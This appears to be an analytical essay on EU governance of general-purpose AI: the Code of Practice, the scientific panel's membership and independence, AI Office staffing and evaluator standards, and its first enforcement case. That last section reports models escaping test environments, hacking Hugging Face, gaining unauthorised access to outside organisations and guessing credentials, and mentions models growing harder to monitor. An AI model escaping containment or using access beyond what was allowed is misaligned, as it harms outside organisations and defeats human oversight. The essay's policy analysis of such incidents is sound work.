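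In its blog post, the trade association also accused the chairs of reviving measures that lawmakers had rejected, above all compulsory third-party assessment. The chairs could answer that they were specifying the Act's duty to evaluate models. Kutterer and Karathanasis found no agreement on whether outside assessment was part of that duty or an addition to it. The final text calls for signatories with systemic-risk models to use independent external evaluators, but exempts models similar to ones already shown to be safe, and providers that search for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The exemptions seem to be a compromise between the two positions.

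### Are the companies co-producers of the rules?

Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026), in *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, go further than the complaint about access and argue that the Code makes large technology companies "co-producers" of regulation, especially in managing systemic risk. They compared the Code with the AI Act and with the ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote for the Commission in 2019, coding passages for, among other things, what counts as a risk and who is responsible for it. The 2019 guidelines treated ethics as a matter for continuing deliberation, with roles for citizens as well as companies. The Code turns ethics into documents: a safety framework, model reports and records of evaluations. In their view, a model becomes trustworthy under the Code once its provider has described and measured it properly, and the public has little part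 in the decision.

The study is a close reading of texts, so it can't show which company obtained which sentence. It also overstates how far the Code neglects the environment, because the Code's documentation form asks for a model's energy consumption. The 2019 guidelines are an awkward standard for comparison, because industry also sat on the expert group that wrote them and critics accused the group of ethics washing, as Oleart and Flores Moleón acknowledge.

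Their argument is much stronger on what the Code requires signatories to do. Each provider defines its own "systemic risk acceptance criteria", the conditions under which it considers the remaining risk low enough to release a model. The chairs decided that every signatory must examine cyber offence, but each company decides how much help to attackers is acceptable. Jasanoff's serviceable truth is supposed to be fair to the people a decision affects, but here the company that profits from the release writes the first draft of the decision. The AI Office can reject the company's criteria, but it has no public benchmark of its own to compare them with.

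Two proposals from November 2026 address this. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) observes that providers decide what "safe" means, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing, yet no rule requires them to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. An open letter from three civil society organisations, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), warns that the most demanding duties rest on providers' self-declarations. It asks the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, for example on compute and evaluation results. Verification would catch false figures, but the AI Office would need something like the taxonomy to see when a company has judged an accurate figure by a lenient standard.

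### Who signed, and who is still writing

On 1 August 2025, Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported the first 26 signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. By spring 2026 the European Commission listed 28 full signatories. In September 2026 the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21, after eight little-known firms had dropped off and one had joined. No leading developer had left, and Anthropic, IBM, Cohere and Aleph Alpha were also still listed.

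Meta refused to sign the Code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code's "over-reach" would "throttle" the development of frontier models in Europe, according to Chatham House. Google had a similar worry about slowing Europe down but signed anyway. The European Commission does list Meta as a signatory of a separate 2026 code on AI-generated content. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are also absent from the list of signatories for the general-purpose AI code.

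Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. The Act provides for a company with less advanced models signing only the parts that apply to it, but doesn't mention a company with advanced models choosing a single chapter. The Commission accepted this, which in effect turned one code into three. Kutterer and Karathanasis had recommended separate codes in March 2025, so that harder parts such as risk mitigation would not delay the less controversial ones.

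The Commission's page on the Code mentioned no revision under way in September 2026, but people are still settling what the existing text means, in less visible places. A taskforce of signatories, chaired by the AI Office, coordinates how companies apply the Code. *AI model developers see EU launch task force* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that it first met at the end of January 2026. In October the Commission published a legal analysis of a single commitment, the duty to divide responsibility for risk within a company. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2026) interprets this as a division into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, and ends with a detailed checklist. The checklist isn't binding, but compliance departments are likely to follow it, and the Commission did not have to put it to 1,000 participants first.

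## How have the panel and the AI Office worked in practice?

The Commission took almost a year to assemble the scientific panel. It called for applicants on 16 June 2025 (European Commission, *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel*, 2025) and appointed the members on 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), two months before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. By the end of November the panel had met three times and helped the Office question OpenAI and Anthropic about models that broke out of their test environments.

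### Who sits on the panel

Member states had to approve the regulation that set up the panel, and they used this to obtain national quotas. Every member state gets at least one expert, and four-fifths of the seats (48 of 60) go to nationals of the EU or of Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland (Zenner, 2025, *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*). The Commission could leave a country out if it had no suitable candidate, or if including one would leave gaps in the panel's expertise. Kai Zenner, a European Parliament adviser who worked on the negotiations over the Act, wanted the Commission to use that exception because he doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus would each have an expert on the most advanced models.

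The Commission filled the quota anyway. Its published list includes 49 nationals of the EU or the wider European Economic Area, and one Swiss member, who also counts toward the quota, brings the total to 50. All 27 member states have at least one national on the panel, and seven have three, the most that the Commission allowed. The other ten members come from Australia, Canada, China, Egypt, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and the United States.

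The quota has probably excluded less expertise than Zenner feared, because it is based on members' nationality, not where they work. Mantas Mazeika, one of the two Lithuanians, is a research scientist at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit (CAIS, 2026). Other European members have built their careers in Britain or the United States.

Most members work at universities, and ten belong to a European network of machine-learning researchers, according to ELLIS (2026). The Commission describes the members as technical experts and lists fields including capability evaluation, risk mitigation, cyber offence, the providers' own cybersecurity and the measurement of compute. The list omits law and fundamental rights, although members Céline Castets-Renard and Michèle Finck are law professors. The panel also includes Emilija Stojmenova Duh, a former Slovenian minister for digital transformation,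 and Halldóra Mogensen, a former member of the Icelandic parliament.

The panel's members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk and governance at Cambridge, as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. Moës has led The Future Society, a policy organisation that co-wrote the November 2026 open letter calling for full enforcement of the Act.

### Independent of whom?

In the regulation on the panel, the European Commission (2025) bars members from working for a provider, or holding a contract with one, where this could affect their independence. Members must declare any interest that others might reasonably see as compromising, including those of close relatives, and the Commission publishes the declarations alongside their biographies. Disclosure helps with ties that nobody knew about. On this panel, though, the ties that matter most are common knowledge:

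| Connection | Panel members |
|---|---|
| Chaired or vice-chaired the Code of Practice | Yoshua Bengio, Matthias Samwald, Markus Anderljung, Céline Castets-Renard |
| Have worked at organisations that evaluate models with providers' cooperation | Marius Hobbhahn and Charlotte Stix (Apollo Research), Hjalmar Wijk and Michael Chen (METR), Adam Gleave (FAR.AI) |
| Current or former members of one Cambridge centre, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lorenzo Pacchiardi, José Hernández-Orallo, Charlotte Stix, Anna Katariina Wisakanto |

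The University of Cambridge lists the five in the last row. The count of five in the second row is a minimum, because other members may have done similar work.

Zenner argued before the appointments that the panel needed these people. He reasoned that outside researchers who have tested advanced models know how to examine a company's claims, and that the best researchers usually have some contact with industry through grants, policy work or contracts to probe models for weaknesses. He thought these ties were acceptable if enough other members had none and the panel as a whole was impartial.

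The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) had taken the opposite view a year earlier. Its letter *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024) argues that AI companies have spent years funding think tanks and academics to influence regulators indirectly, and that the Commission therefore can't manage conflicts of interest and has to eliminate them. ICCL also warns that providers could overturn decisions in court, citing a pharmaceutical company's successful challenge in March 2024 over the impartiality of expert advice. It says the EU already funds enough excellent academics to fill the panel, and that experts with conflicts could join the Advisory Forum.

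A ban that strict would have excluded most of the panel members with first-hand knowledge of unreleased models. Few academics have that experience, because the companies decide who gets access. But that control also weakens Zenner's position, because an evaluator that upsets a company may not be invited back, and so depends on the company even if it takes no money. The panel's impartiality as a group offers little reassurance either, because a rapporteur and two contributors do the work on a given task and are the only members who see the company's documents.

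Another limitation of the rules is that they protect the panel only from providers. Evaluation organisations also have interests at stake, since the AI Office is now deciding who counts as a qualified evaluator and how much access evaluators should get. The Irish Times (2026) reported that the Commission had hired one such organisation, METR, among other specialists, to help spot signs of models evading human control. METR also tests models with the cooperation of their providers, and two people who have worked there sit on the panel. None of this suggests that METR's work is unreliable, but it does mean that the Commission would struggle to get a second opinion from people with no connection to those who gave the first.

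The complaint about a narrow circle also applies to the Code. Four of its 13 chairs and vice-chairs now advise the AI Office, which interprets and enforces it. Their knowledge of what the text was meant to do is useful, but they have little reason to tell the Office that a measure they drafted doesn't work. Their confidentiality declarations may also keep them from explaining to the other 56 panel members why a passage is worded as it is.

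The table lists 13 different people, far fewer than the 31 needed for an alert. The risk is that they could have too much influence in small teams and in setting the agenda, and recusal could deal with much of it. The panel has 60 members, so the Commission can find a rapporteur on evaluator standards who has never worked for an evaluator, and one on the Code who did not write it.

The panel's independence from the Office is harder to judge. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) names Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as the AI Office's new Lead Scientific Adviser. Abate was still on the list of panel members when the Commission updated it on 5 November. If he remains an active member, he belongs both to the Office and to the panel that is supposed to advise and warn it independently. He might be a good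 link between them, but he should not vote on an alert about a model he has assessed for the Office.

### A small office and its outside evaluators

The Office has far fewer specialists than its powers suggest. In July 2026, the unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Commissioner Henna Virkkunen had told the European Parliament that the safety unit had over 40 people, in an Office of more than 140 (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The two figures may reflect different ways of counting, but both are small for a team that has to follow every leading developer.

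Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* puts the safety unit and the compliance unit together at 71 people, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027. That would bring them to roughly 111. The policy organisation Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

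Even when posts are funded, the AI Office has struggled to fill them. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, lightly taxed, while technical staff at the top AI companies can earn millions. Applications for Lead Scientific Adviser closed in December 2024, more than a year and a half before the Commission announced Abate's appointment.

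The AI Office is so small that it needs others to do much of the testing, so it has to decide whose results to trust. On 15 July 2026, it presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposal for scoring outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Under the proposal, evaluators should know the field they are testing, such as biology or cybersecurity, and be free of the provider's managerial, financial and operational influence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the workshop report that followed in October, records broad support and requests to clarify how to score financial and managerial independence.

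Scoring evaluators strictly could backfire, because the Code exempts providers that can't find a qualified one, and according to Lawfare, few people can assess the most advanced models. If only a handful of organisations meet the Office's standard, more providers will be able to use the exemption, but a low standard would let them choose a friendly evaluator. Technical evidence, such as how often inexperienced evaluators miss a dangerous capability, can inform the choice of standard, but the Office also has to decide which of these two outcomes it considers worse.

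In November the Office turned to a more intrusive method, embedded evaluations, in which outsiders work inside a company for an extended period with employee-like access to its internal models, staff and documents. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invites proposals for a January 2027 workshop on the method. If an agent had escaped during an internal test three months earlier, an embedded evaluator could read the incident records, while an evaluator given the finished model for two weeks would probably learn little about the escape.

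But evaluators who spend months inside a company may come to see problems the way the company does. The Office asks about cooling-off periods, the rotation of evaluators, and when a company may redact or delay what evaluators publish. It points applicants to proposals by Apollo Research and by GovAI, a British research organisation where Anderljung has worked. Both organisations have thought about the subject longer than most and have links to the panel.

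### The first enforcement case

Before August 2026, the Office relied mostly on what the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues, in which it discussed risk management with providers. It still describes them as its first tool of choice. Events that summer showed how much they depend on what a company chooses to report.

In May, OpenAI models got out of a testing environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) states that the Commission later acknowledged that OpenAI had not sent it the report the Act required. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data sets. An Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered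 three companies' systems during a test, after guessing credentials that it took to be within the test's scope.

The Commission first used its new powers to request information from companies. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests, and the Commission confirmed this on 1 September. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a preliminary step that may lead to a formal investigation. The Office asked the providers of the most advanced models about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. It separately approached providers that had not published the required summary of their training data.

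The AI Office sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding the documents they had provided voluntarily insufficient, according to Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, citing Euronews. Formal requests, unlike voluntary exchanges, carry the threat of fines.

Virkkunen opened a special meeting of the panel on 9 October. The members discussed the loss-of-control incidents, whether people can still monitor what advanced models are doing, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. After the meeting, the panel contributed questions to the Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Commission says these requests covered every case in which a model had breached containment, any effects in the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and security. According to Uuk, the Commission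 also asked in November about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November. The Office told members about its enforcement work and the subjects on which it wanted scientific advice, and invited them to suggest others. Members then began to plan work on evaluations; cyber risk; manipulation and "socio-technical risks"; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; and loss of control. Apart from evaluations, these subjects are close to the Code's list of compulsory risks. The term "socio-technical" is vague and may allow the panel to cover discrimination, which the Code's drafters had moved off that list, but a member will have to add it to the panel's work.

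### Does the Act cover a model that escapes from a test?

The companies' best defence may be that the Act does not cover what happened. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development on a model before its provider places it on the market, and Constantin reports that lawyers therefore consider testing outside the Act's scope. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, centred on placing products on the market, and that there is no consensus on how the Office's powers apply to unreleased models.

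The Commission says that the duties on systemic risk apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", beginning with its large pre-training run. The Act gives this reading some support, because providers have to notify the Commission when they know that a model in development will meet the conditions for systemic risk. That requirement would make little sense if their duties began only at release.

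Article 2's exclusion also has an exception for testing in real-world conditions. The exception seems a poor fit for an agent loose on the internet, because the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, and nobody at OpenAI intended to try out a model on Hugging Face. The Commission therefore does better to rely on its lifecycle argument.

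The dispute may not matter for some of the incidents. Stan reports that one of the OpenAI models in the Hugging Face attack was its flagship, Sol. If OpenAI was already offering Sol in the EU, it was not testing the model before release, and the exclusion would not protect the company. The Office can establish this by asking which models escaped and when each went on sale. The dispute has to be settled only for a model that has never been on the market.

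Even if the Commission wins the argument, its strongest powers suit these cases badly. A recall, for example, has no effect on a model the company never released. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out to Soares that a provider can also say it has shut down the model and now uses another. He thinks the Office should check whether OpenAI and Anthropic are keeping their commitments under the Code, and make clear what it could require of them, such as cutting models off from the internet until they fix the safety problems. This seems better, because poor containment is a fault in how a company works, so it will carry over to its next model.

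The panel's members can judge whether a test environment was secure by the field's standards and whether a company's changes would have stopped the escape. The EU's courts have the final say on whether the Act covers the test.

### Has the panel issued an alert?

The public record to early December 2026 contains no qualified alert. The Commission's accounts of the panel's meetings don't mention one, although it may not have to publish any alerts it receives.

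An alert would have added little to the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, because it would have made the Office decide whether to use its powers, and the Office had started using them before the special meeting. Contributing questions was quicker, required no majority, and gave the panel a part in an ongoing investigation.

It is hard to tell how much difference the panel made. Monitoring was on the agenda on 9 October and appeared in the Commission's questions in November, so the experts may have pressed for it. But the Commission may have put monitoring on the agenda because it already intended to ask about it. The Commission's account doesn't show which questions came from the panel or whether the Office rejected any.

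This kind of influence works only while the Office wants the help. It would not be enough if the Office had chosen not to examine a model or was reluctant to confront a company. The Office can leave out a panel member's suggested question without replying, but it has to decide what to do about an alert, even if it never explains the decision.
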